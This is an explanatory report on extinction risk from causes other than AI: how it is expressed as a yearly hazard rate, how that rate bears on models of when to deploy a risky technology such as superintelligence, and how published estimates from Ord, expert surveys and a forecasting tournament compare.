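# Is extinction risk from causes other than AI constant, and can it be lowered?

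## What background extinction risk is and how it is expressed as a yearly rate

A society that could use a dangerous but useful technology can use it now or wait. Waiting gives engineers time to make the technology safer, but it also means living longer with every other danger, including some that the technology might have removed. The standard example is superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might kill everyone if it is built badly, but it might help contain pandemics or deflect asteroids if it is built well. A large geoengineering project, which would deliberately alter the climate, poses a similar choice.

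Background extinction risk is the risk that, while people wait to deploy a technology, humanity goes extinct from some other cause. Models of when to deploy usually express it as a yearly rate, λ (the Greek letter lambda). They weigh it against the deployment risk q(t), the chance that deploying the technology at time t ends in extinction. The chance that deployment succeeds is p = 1 − q, and the rate of safety progress, k, is the proportion by which q falls each year as safety work proceeds. Delay adds a lot of background risk if λ is high and almost none if it is very low. The best time to deploy therefore depends a good deal on λ, which nobody can measure directly, and on whether it is reasonable to treat λ as constant, as many of the models do.

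### What counts as extinction

Extinction risk is the chance that no humans survive. Many published figures measure a wider category, existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), called a risk existential if it threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch, described two such cases: a collapse that leaves people as foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never loses power. People survive in both, so neither counts towards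 extinction risk.

The difference between extinction risk and existential risk matters when choosing a value for λ. Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20 percent total existential risk this century were fairly typical. Those estimates include outcomes other than extinction, and they include risk from AI, which a background rate for AI timing has to leave out. An existential-risk estimate is usually an upper bound on extinction risk from the same causes, but not always, because Bostrom's "humanity" includes whatever our descendants become. If people gradually modified themselves into another species, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, but this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

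It seems fair for a planner who cares about humanity's whole future to use the wider figure, provided the planner also widens q to include permanent dictatorship and the other outcomes that figure covers. Comparing a broad λ with a narrow q makes waiting look worse than it is.

Extinction is also a much narrower category than disaster. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the 99 percent war would leave about 80 million survivors. Nuclear war's contribution to λ is therefore its yearly probability multiplied by the chance that such a war leaves no survivors.

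λ also excludes ordinary death. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper about how mortality and extinction each make people impatient, notes that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. The paper uses "background" for sources such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. In a model of when to deploy AI, the background must also include nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

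### From a century's risk to a yearly rate

A hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through the arithmetic for the loss of human control over AI, and the same arithmetic applies to other catastrophes. Hazards add up over time, so twelve months at 0.01 a month total 0.12. The chance that the catastrophe happens during those months is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is a little under 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

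Survival probability, S(t), is the chance of still being here at time t. Over a short interval the world loses a fraction λ of whatever survival probability it has left, so

dS/dt = −λS,

and if λ is constant the solution is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

If λ changes from year to year, the exponent is minus the total hazard accumulated up to t.

Most estimates are given as a probability per century, which can be converted to a yearly rate by solving the formula for λ. For example, if the risk of extinction were 10 percent per century, then e^(−100λ) = 0.9, so λ = −ln(0.9)/100, which is about 0.00105, or 0.105 percent a year. Dividing 10 percent by 100 gives 0.1 percent, which is close enough for nearly any purpose. The 2022 essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses this shortcut for natural hazards, whose probabilities are so low that the error is negligible. The shortcut is inaccurate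 only when the risk per century is large. A 50 percent risk corresponds to 0.69 percent a year, while dividing by 100 gives 0.5 percent.

A more serious problem is that the conversion spreads the risk evenly, although a figure for a whole century doesn't show when the risk occurs. If the entire 10 percent falls in the first decade, a ten-year delay starting now carries a 10 percent chance of extinction, compared with about 1 percent under the constant rate. If the risk falls entirely after 2080, the same delay carries no risk. The chance of surviving the century is 90 percent in all three cases. For someone deciding how long to wait, the path of λ over the next few years therefore matters far more than the century's total.

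With a constant rate, extinction is certain eventually, however small λ is, because the chance of surviving to time t, e^(−λt), goes to zero as t grows. The average time until extinction is 1/λ, or about 950 years in the illustration. The chance of surviving falls to 50 percent after about 660 years and to 37 percent after 950. Making λ a thousand times smaller raises the average to 950,000 years, but extinction is still certain. In such a model, never deploying the technology therefore leads to certain extinction, which biases the model toward deploying it eventually, however dangerous it is.

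That conclusion depends on the assumption that the hazard is constant. If the hazard starts at the same 0.105 percent but falls by 1 percent of its value every year, the hazard accumulated over all future time is roughly 0.105, and humanity has about a 90 percent chance of never succumbing to it. The constant and declining cases are hard to tell apart this year. Whether the real background risk is closer to constant or declining is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what drives each individual hazard.

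Although the formula is the same one physicists use for radioactive decay, λ cannot be measured in the same way, because nobody can observe a large sample of civilisations and count how many end. Ord told Fitch that measuring a 1 percent chance by experiment might take a thousand trials, and that for existential risks one has to use evidential probabilities, based on the best available evidence and some inductive reasoning. Bostrom likewise takes probability here to mean the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence.

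Very small values of λ deserve suspicion because the analysis behind them may contain a mistake. Suppose a calculation puts a hazard at one in a billion per year, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the hazard is really one in ten thousand per year. The possibility of error then contributes one in ten million per year, a hundred times the calculated risk.

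### State risk and transition risk

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up over time while the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risk, which comes from passing through a change. In chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls step risk "transition risk", the more common name in work on timing.

Asteroids are the clearest example of state risk. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *State vs. step risk*, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029, unless somebody deflects it. The first superintelligent AI is the usual example of transition risk. The danger arrives with the system, and taking ten years to build it instead of five does not in itself increase that danger, though the extra years can change how well prepared people are. In a timing model, λ therefore represents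 the state risks, and q represents the transition risk of the technology in question.

Some hazards do not fit neatly into one category, because a transition can leave behind a state risk that keeps λ higher afterwards. The wiki entry argues that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones transition risks, and that most of the danger therefore lies in transitions, since human-made risks are much larger. Nuclear weapons complicate this argument. Their invention was a transition, but it created a lasting risk that rises and falls with relations between the nuclear powers, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* accordingly lists nuclear war as a state risk. The same essay treats synthetic biology as a transition risk, though the ability to make a lethal pathogen, once widespread, would presumably remain a danger every year afterwards.

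AI itself can carry both sorts of risk. In Gan's model, training a stronger system brings a risk that depends on how much capability increases, and using a system brings a risk each month that depends on how capable it is. Slowing development leaves the total training risk unchanged but adds to the risk from use. A pause stops the training risk while it lasts, but the systems already in use still add risk every month.

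### How a first event becomes an extinction

So far λ has been a single number. It is really a sum over many hazards, and each hazard has an internal structure that determines how people could lower it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, split the probability that a given hazard causes extinction into three factors:

c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it becomes global once it starts, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe kills everyone or permanently prevents recovery. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g, and resilience lowers e.

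The split also works for rates if c becomes the number of catastrophes that start per year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous engineered pathogen is released, by accident or on purpose, once every 50 years on average, that one release in ten becomes a global catastrophe, and that one global catastrophe in a hundred leaves no survivors. The contribution to λ is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 50,000 a year. If well-stocked refuges halved the last factor, the contribution would drop to one in 100,000 a year, so people can lower an extinction rate without preventing any of the initial events. Halving either of the other two factors would lower the contribution by the same amount.

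Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude from this that factors should be compared by how many times each can be halved for the same money, not by the absolute size of the change. A factor close to 1 tends to be a poor target. For example, a large asteroid impact does global damage almost at once, so g is near 1 and little can be done to lower it. It is more useful to find and deflect asteroids beforehand and to secure food supplies for the dark years after an impact. A pandemic, by contrast, grows step by step, which gives people time to respond, and to cause extinction it would have to reach isolated peoples, submarine crews and anyone in a shelter.

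The same weapon can also cause extinction in different ways. A false alarm might start a nuclear war whose smoke ruins harvests everywhere. Or a conventional war might escalate to a nuclear one that destroys civilisation, leaving survivors who never recover and later die out from something an advanced society would have survived. Grain stores help more in the first case than in the second.

The hazards are not entirely separate, although multiplying three factors for each one and adding up the results treats them as if they were. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that two global catastrophes in close succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone, because the first has already weakened the defences. Some conditions also raise many hazards at once without directly causing extinction. Ord gives the example of war between great powers, and told Fitch that ruling it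 out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk. This interdependence makes λ harder to estimate, but it also means that a single improvement, such as a lasting peace, can lower several terms of the sum at once.

### Where to count a pathogen designed with AI

A last difficulty is deciding which risks count as background. If someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone, one analyst will classify this as an AI risk and another as a biological risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes among AI risks a scenario in which a superintelligent system makes bioweapons and drones and humanity dies out. In their table of examples, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list terrorists who release an engineered virus separately from an AI agent that kills humans. The overlap is likely to grow. Hendrycks,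 Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that widely available AI with a virologist's skills would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, using the AI as a tool.

A timing model needs to separate AI risk from background risk because they have opposite effects on the case for waiting. In a simple list of dangers, it hardly matters which category an event falls under, as long as it appears once. Suppose an analyst takes the AI risk, q, from a survey about AI and the background rate, λ, from a survey about biological threats. If both groups of respondents had AI-designed pathogens in mind, the same risk is counted twice. Inflating q strengthens the case for waiting and inflating λ strengthens the case for haste, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* risks this error. It combines Ord's separate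 estimates for non-AI future technologies, including engineered pandemics, as if they were independent, and compares the total with his estimate for AI. The comparison holds only if the pandemic estimate includes no risk from AI.

The clearest way to separate the two risks is to ask what deployment would change. A pathogen that a newly deployed superintelligence makes belongs in q, while one that terrorists make with weaker AI tools before deployment belongs in λ. The size of the second risk depends on what the delay stops. If it stops only superintelligence while AI tools for biology keep improving, the threat from those tools may well grow during the wait, and λ with it. If it freezes all AI capabilities, λ should include only what people can do with the tools they already have. Two analysts who agree on the facts about pathogens could therefore use different values of λ in the same model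 because they have different delays in mind.

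## When to deploy a risky technology if the background rate is constant

In 2021 Damon Binder proposed a model of this choice that Bostrom (2026) calls minimalist in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Humanity faces a background extinction rate λ and can deploy superintelligent AI at any date. Deployment either makes humanity safe for good or kills everyone. The planner wants only to make eventual success as likely as possible, no matter when it comes.

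### The rule for waiting

To succeed at date t, people have to survive the background risk until t, and then the deployment has to work. The chance of both is

W(t) = S(t)p(t).

Since dS/dt = −λS, the chance of success changes with the date at the rate

dW/dt = S(t)[p′(t) − λp(t)],

where p′ is the yearly increase in p. S is always positive, so a later date is better as long as the bracket is positive, which means as long as

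p′/p > λ.

The planner should wait while the proportional yearly gain in p, p′/p, exceeds the background rate λ, and deploy when the two are equal. Because p is never more than 1, p′/p is at least as large as p′, so waiting is right whenever p′ exceeds λ. For example, if another year of safety work would add half a percentage point to p, and λ is 0.1 percent, the planner should wait whatever p is.

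The rule only compares one moment with the next, so it can mislead if safety work stalls for a few years and then jumps ahead. A planner who expects a jump should compare W before and after it. The problem doesn't arise if deployment risk falls exponentially, q(t) = q₀e^(−kt), where q₀ is the risk today. Then p′ = kq, and the condition for deploying becomes

kq/(1 − q) = λ.

The left side shrinks steadily as q falls, so there is a single best date. Solving for the risk at that date, and then for the date itself, gives

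q* = λ/(λ + k) and t* = ln(q₀/q*)/k.

If q₀ is already below q*, the best date to deploy is today. Because q* doesn't depend on q₀, the planner should wait longer to deploy a more dangerous technology, but accepts the same risk in the end. That risk is roughly λ/k when λ is much smaller than k.

### From a rate to a date

Suppose that deployment today would carry a 50 percent risk and that k = 0.1, so the risk falls by about a tenth each year. The table gives the best deployment date for each of four background rates. The lowest rate is close to Ord's estimate for all natural hazards, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* quotes as 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year.

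| Background rate λ, per year | Deployment risk accepted, q* | Best date, t* | Background risk during the wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 107 years | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 3.8% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years | 16% | 77% |

In every row, the background risk during the wait is greater than the risk from the deployment that follows. For example, when λ is 0.1 percent, the planner accepts a background risk of nearly 4 percent to reduce the deployment risk from 50 percent to 1 percent.

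The deployment date depends on the logarithm of λ. If λ is ten times lower, it is worth waiting for q to fall about ten times further, which takes ln(10)/0.1, or 23 years, at k = 0.1. A hundredfold error in λ moves the date by about 46 years. Errors of that size are quite possible, given how little anyone can observe about λ.

Moderate errors in estimating the background rate affect the deployment date more than the chance of success. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a planner who knows it waits 39 years and has a 95.2 percent chance of success. A planner who believes the rate is 0.01 percent waits 62 years and has a 93.9 percent chance, while one who believes it is 1 percent waits 17 years and has an 89.4 percent chance. Hundredfold errors reduce the chance of success more. If the true rate is 1 percent and the planner believes it is 0.01 percent, the chance falls from 77 to 54 percent.

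The other input, k, is just as uncertain. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan's own scenario takes its targets from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which corresponds to a k of about 1.03 a year. If q fell that fast, the best date at λ = 0.1 percent would be 6 years away instead of 39, and a hundredfold error in λ would move it by only four or five years.

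Very slow progress can also make the best deployment date earlier, because each year of waiting reduces q by less. At λ = 0.1 percent and q₀ = 50 percent, the wait is longest, about 230 years, when q falls by a third of a percent a year. If q falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the planner should deploy immediately. Bostrom found the same pattern in a different model, with the longest delays at intermediate-to-slow rates of progress.

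The sensitivity to λ also depends on the shape of the curve. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that the risk falls in a straight line instead of exponentially, dropping one percentage point a year from 50 percent to zero. By the quick test, the planner should then wait the full 50 years for any λ below 1 percent. The same is true at exactly 1 percent, so all four rows of the table would show the same date. The essay puts the yearly risk from natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003 percent, some 300 times smaller than the yearly gain in safety, so on these assumptions the case for waiting is strong.

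With an exponential curve, each year of waiting brings a smaller gain, and λ determines when the gains become too small to justify waiting. A straight line keeps the yearly gain constant, which seems least believable near the end, where the last percentage point of risk would have to be as easy to remove as the first. The essay acknowledges that, with diminishing returns, the yearly gain would at some point drop below the risk from other new technologies.

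### Why deployment is eventually right

The model's strongest result doesn't depend on k at all. Suppose λ may vary but never drops below some positive floor, λ_min. Deploying today succeeds with probability p₀. Waiting until t succeeds with probability at most e^(−λ_min·t), even if the technology has become perfectly safe by then. Waiting is therefore worse than deploying today once

t > ln(1/p₀)/λ_min.

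With a background rate of 0.1 percent a year and a technology that has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the limit on waiting is 693 years. At a 99 percent chance, it is about 4,600 years. As long as the technology has some chance of working, there is a date by which the planner should have deployed it. If safety work achieves nothing, p′ is zero and the planner should deploy today, even at 99 percent risk.

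The algebra is correct, but the result depends on eventual extinction being certain, as it is if the background rate never falls below some positive level. Under the declining rate from the previous section, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving without the technology. A planner who cares about survival should then refuse a technology that has a 15 percent deployment risk and will never get safer, because using it would lower the chance of survival to 85 percent. If the rate stayed at its starting value forever, the same planner should use the technology at once.

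The theorem is really a claim about the hazard centuries from now. I doubt that anyone has evidence for a floor on that timescale.

 The dates in the table rest on firmer ground, since a 39-year wait depends only on the rate over the next four decades.

### What the other assumptions do

Binder's model assumes that success ends all other risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes the same assumption, on the grounds that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to remove every remaining danger. If some danger persisted, success would be worth less. This report discusses that case later, along with changing rates.

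The model also counts every failure as extinction. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If only half of failures killed everyone, a planner who cares only about extinction could halve q₀. The acceptable risk q* would stay the same, and at k = 0.1 the best date would be about seven years earlier. A planner who considers permanent loss of control no better than extinction should keep the original q₀.

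Deployment is a single event in the model, although companies may well release and integrate such systems gradually. Bostrom argues that the main trade-off carries over to a gradual process. With gradual deployment, however, AI systems already in use add risk during the wait. Gan applies Binder's condition to this case. A month's pause is worth taking if the safety knowledge it adds, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of running the current system for that month. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a pause at the start easily passes this test. A pause from about month 16 onward fails it, because the current system is dangerous by then and little of the total hazard remains to be prevented.

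An attempt at deployment might also simply not work. The rule stays the same as long as the failed attempt does no harm and uses few resources.

Finally, the calculation counts only whether success is reached, so success in 107 years is as good as success tomorrow, even though nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then. Bostrom's 2026 model, covered in a later section, counts their lives and gives much shorter delays.

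### Governments that count only their own survival

A government that cares mainly about its own survival should use a higher λ than the one for humanity as a whole, because its λ must also include events that would destroy it but leave other people alive, such as a nuclear war that wiped out only its country.

Suppose humanity's background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year and a threatened government's risk of destruction is 1 percent a year. With k = 0.1, humanity should wait until the deployment risk falls to 1 percent, but the government should deploy at 9 percent, 22 years earlier. If it does, humanity's chance of success drops from 95.2 to 89.4 percent. The drop is the same as when the planner overestimated λ tenfold, although here nobody has made a mistake. In a crisis, a government that sees a 10 percent yearly chance of its own destruction should, by this rule, accept a deployment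 risk of 50 percent.

Self-interest sometimes favours waiting. Even the government with a 1 percent rate should wait 17 years if the risk today is 50 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly concludes that a state's own best response to a rival is to pause if catastrophic risk is above a threshold that depends on the capability gap between them.

Competition can also cause haste without any threat to survival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and each count only their own share of the hazard. In an illustrative calibration, they finish the dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk, averaged over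 two methods of calculation. Peace between states would lower a government's λ but leave this commercial motive in place.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race don't weigh risk the way the rule requires. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum that differed between groups. Players chose it about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and weaker evidence suggested that falling behind had the same effect. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis, and players risked only their own winnings, so the game is weak evidence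 of how a government would act when risking everyone's lives.

### When sharing a safety technique raises the risk

Because the two thresholds differ, a published safety technique might lower q enough for a threatened government to deploy the technology, but not enough for deployment to be in humanity's interest.

Whether this raises total risk depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a cautious coalition could deploy now at a 2 percent risk but plans to wait seven years, until the risk falls to 1 percent. The threatened government's risk is 30 percent and will take twelve years to fall to its threshold of 9 percent, so the coalition will deploy first. Humanity's total risk, including seven years of background risk, is about 1.7 percent. If the coalition publishes a technique that cuts the government's risk to 5 percent, the government will deploy at once, and the total risk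 will rise to 5 percent. A technique that cut the government's risk to 1 percent would lower the total risk instead.

Sharing helps if there is no cautious coalition. A government whose risk is falling steadily will eventually deploy at 9 percent. A technique that cuts the risk from 12 percent to 8 makes it deploy about three years sooner, but at 8 percent risk instead of 9. Sharing therefore does harm only if somebody more careful would have deployed first, or if something else would have held the government back.

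Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. The standard example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers offset most of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* shows that the effect can arise even when an AI company has no rivals. The company chooses how capable a system to deploy, x, given the amount of safety work, a, that others have done. Its chance of survival is e^(−x/a), and survival is worth x + u to it, where u is the value of life without AI. The company does best by choosing x = a − u, which makes the chance of survival e^(−1+u/a).

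If u is 1, a company with one unit of safety work deploys nothing, and survival is certain. With two units, it deploys a system that leaves a 61 percent chance of survival, and with four units the chance is 47 percent. More safety work lowers the chance of survival because the company responds by deploying a more capable system.

This result depends on the company always gaining from more capability. If capability stops being useful beyond some point, more safety work eventually raises the chance of survival. In the same example, if x is capped at 3, forty units of safety work raise that chance to 93 percent. Aviation seems to have followed this path. The first aeroplanes were so dangerous that hardly anyone flew, early improvements led to more flying and more deaths, and later ones made flying very safe, since passengers gain little from a more reckless flight.

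*Safety Not Guaranteed* models technology races between rival states. In the model, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety improvements when the competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. The effect of a close race depends on how hostile the states are. If they are moderately hostile, a state that is behind holds off on deploying unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the state that is behind cuts corners on safety, and catching up would lower the shared risk.

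*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the harmful range the "dangerous valley problem" and suggests licensing, with regulators able to block any deployment that carries more risk than society will accept. In Binder's terms, licensing would hold every actor to humanity's threshold (1 percent in the example), whatever the actor's own λ. Developers could then share safety techniques without tempting anyone to deploy at a 5 percent risk. But the regulator would need to be able to tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent one before deployment, and to have authority over the governments with the strongest reasons to hurry.

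## Estimates of extinction risk from causes other than AI

Several examples above use a rate of 0.1 percent a year, the same figure that writers on extinction have borrowed for years from the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern's team argued that nobody's welfare should count for less merely because they are born later. They accepted only one reason for discounting future welfare itself, which was that humanity might die out before the people in question could exist. On this view, the discount rate is the hazard rate of extinction. At 0.1 percent a year, welfare in a hundred years gets 90.5 percent of the weight of welfare today, because humanity has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving that long.

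The team did not derive the 0.1 percent from a study of hazards. In the technical annex they conceded that an almost 10 percent chance of extinction per century seems high, and that if the rate had always been that high, humanity's survival so far would be remarkable. But a high figure was cautious for their purpose, because it gives future people less weight and so weakens the Review's case for cutting emissions. In a model of when to deploy AI, a high λ shortens the wait, so choosing a high figure is no longer cautious.

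Others have since cited the number as if it were an estimate. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* settles on roughly 10 percent per century, based partly on Stern's figure. It also lists a 2016 report that cites sources already on the list.

### Ord's estimates by cause

Ord intended the figures in *The Precipice* (2020) as estimates. For the hundred years to 2120, he put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 from other human-made risks. He put it at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and the same for all other natural hazards together. His estimate for AI was 1 in 10, and his total was 1 in 6.

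Combining Ord's non-AI risks as if they were independent gives 8.7 percent over a century, or about 0.09 percent a year. This is almost the same as Stern's rate, but the agreement doesn't confirm the figure because Stern's team assumed its rate. Engineered pandemics and the two broad categories of human-made risk make up 96 percent of Ord's non-AI total. The two broad categories alone make up more than half, and they are hard to check because neither corresponds to a single mechanism that researchers could study. Without these two categories, λ drops to a little under 0.04 percent a year.

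These figures are for existential risk, not extinction risk, and later writers sometimes confuse the two. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, cites Ord's 1 in 6 as a probability of human extinction. The figures are also one author's judgment, and Ord warned readers not to treat them as objective or precise. He explained that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). That margin is wide for a timing model, since a tenfold error in λ moved the best deployment date by 23 years in the earlier example.

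In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that climate risk had gone down since the book and nuclear risk had gone up. He described developments in both directions for pandemics, but gave no new numbers for any of these risks. Nuclear war and climate change are such small entries in the 2020 table that even doubling the nuclear risk would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the century's total. Any large revision would have to come from pandemics or from the broad categories.

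Ord also pointed out that an estimate can fall because people reduced the risk or because researchers learned more about it. Expected carbon emissions fell partly because people acted. Climate scientists also now assign a lower chance to extreme warming from a given amount of carbon, because they narrowed their estimates and not because the climate changed. Only the fall in expected emissions is a case of people lowering λ. Falling estimates are therefore not enough to show that the background risk is falling.

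### Surveys and a tournament

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 19 percent for extinction from all causes and 5 percent for extinction from superintelligent AI. People who attend such a conference presumably take these risks more seriously than most experts do. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and told readers to treat the results with caution.

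In that survey, weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build devices atom by atom, tied with AI as the largest single cause, at 5 percent. Fourteen years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise, and its published breakdown by cause had no entry for nanotechnology. Ideas about which dangers to list evidently change with fashion, which is some reason to keep a category for unforeseen risks, even though its probability is hard to estimate.

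The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, whom the institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common.

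Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their numbers. Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction in 2100. Instead, as Hadshar explains in an article written with the institute, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring, and gave prizes for good written arguments. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

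The organisers asked about extinction from pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that they feared a debate about how to kill everyone with a disease might produce dangerous information.

The table sets the medians beside Ord's figures. In the specialists' column, each group of experts answers for its own field.

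| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Sandberg and Bostrom, extinction by 2100 | Tournament specialists, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 17% | 19% | 6% | 1% |

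The groups disagree about how the dangers rank as well as how large they are. Ord considers engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens.

### Where the forecasters disagree

Much of the disagreement about pathogens concerns what happens after a catastrophe has begun. The specialists' median probability of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 3 percent, about four times the superforecasters' 0.8 percent, while their medians for extinction differed a hundredfold. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that specialists expect one such catastrophe in three to kill practically everyone, and superforecasters one in eighty. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, the two groups are fairly close on how often a global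 catastrophe happens (c × g) but far apart on whether it ends in extinction (e). The specialists' ratio is rough because it comes from only seven people, but the comparison suggests that evidence about survivors and recovery would reduce uncertainty about λ more than better counts of outbreaks would.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. On engineered pathogens, the gap widened from the first survey to the second, as the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction fell by about a factor of ten and the specialists' rose slightly. But 14 pathogen specialists answered the first survey and only seven the second, so the rise may reflect which specialists stayed.

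The format may explain some of the failure. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant said they had waited more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the remaining experts were unusually open to strange ideas, including that humanity might soon die out.

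It is hard to tell which group forecasts better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks, but this is limited evidence that the superforecasters forecast better. Their advantage in that scoring came from predicting one another, and the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts.

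The institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 out of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with views on long-run risk. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. This matters for background risk too, because anyone who expected slow progress in AI probably also expected AI to be less helpful to people who want to make a pathogen.

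It is also unclear whether people can express such small probabilities. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds (1 in so many) gave extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who are more used to thinking about probability or already had considered views. That is plausible, but even an effect of one order of magnitude would matter as much to a timing model as the difference between Ord's non-AI total and a figure of 1 percent.

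### From forecasts to a background rate

The table below gives background rates, calculated by removing AI from the total risk and spreading the remainder over the years. To remove AI, it divides the chance of surviving everything by the chance of surviving AI, which assumes that AI risk is independent of the other risks. For Ord, it instead combines the separate non-AI entries. The table also includes a newer forecast from Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' predictions. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the site's mean estimate in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

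| Source | Non-AI risk over the period | Yearly rate if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 15% | 0.17% |
| Ord | 8.7% | 0.09% |
| Tournament specialists | 3% | 0.04% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.6% | 0.008% |
| Superforecasters, only the causes they rated separately | 0.09% | 0.001% |

The highest rate is about 150 times the lowest. In the earlier example, the best date would be 34 years away with the rate at the top of the table and 84 years away with the rate at the bottom.

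The last two rows come from the same superforecasters. Their separate medians for nuclear war, pathogens and other natural hazards add up to 0.09 percent, but subtracting their median for AI from their median for all causes leaves about 0.6 percent. The gap may exist only because medians don't have to add up. It may also mean that superforecasters, like Ord, attribute most of the background risk to something not on the list.

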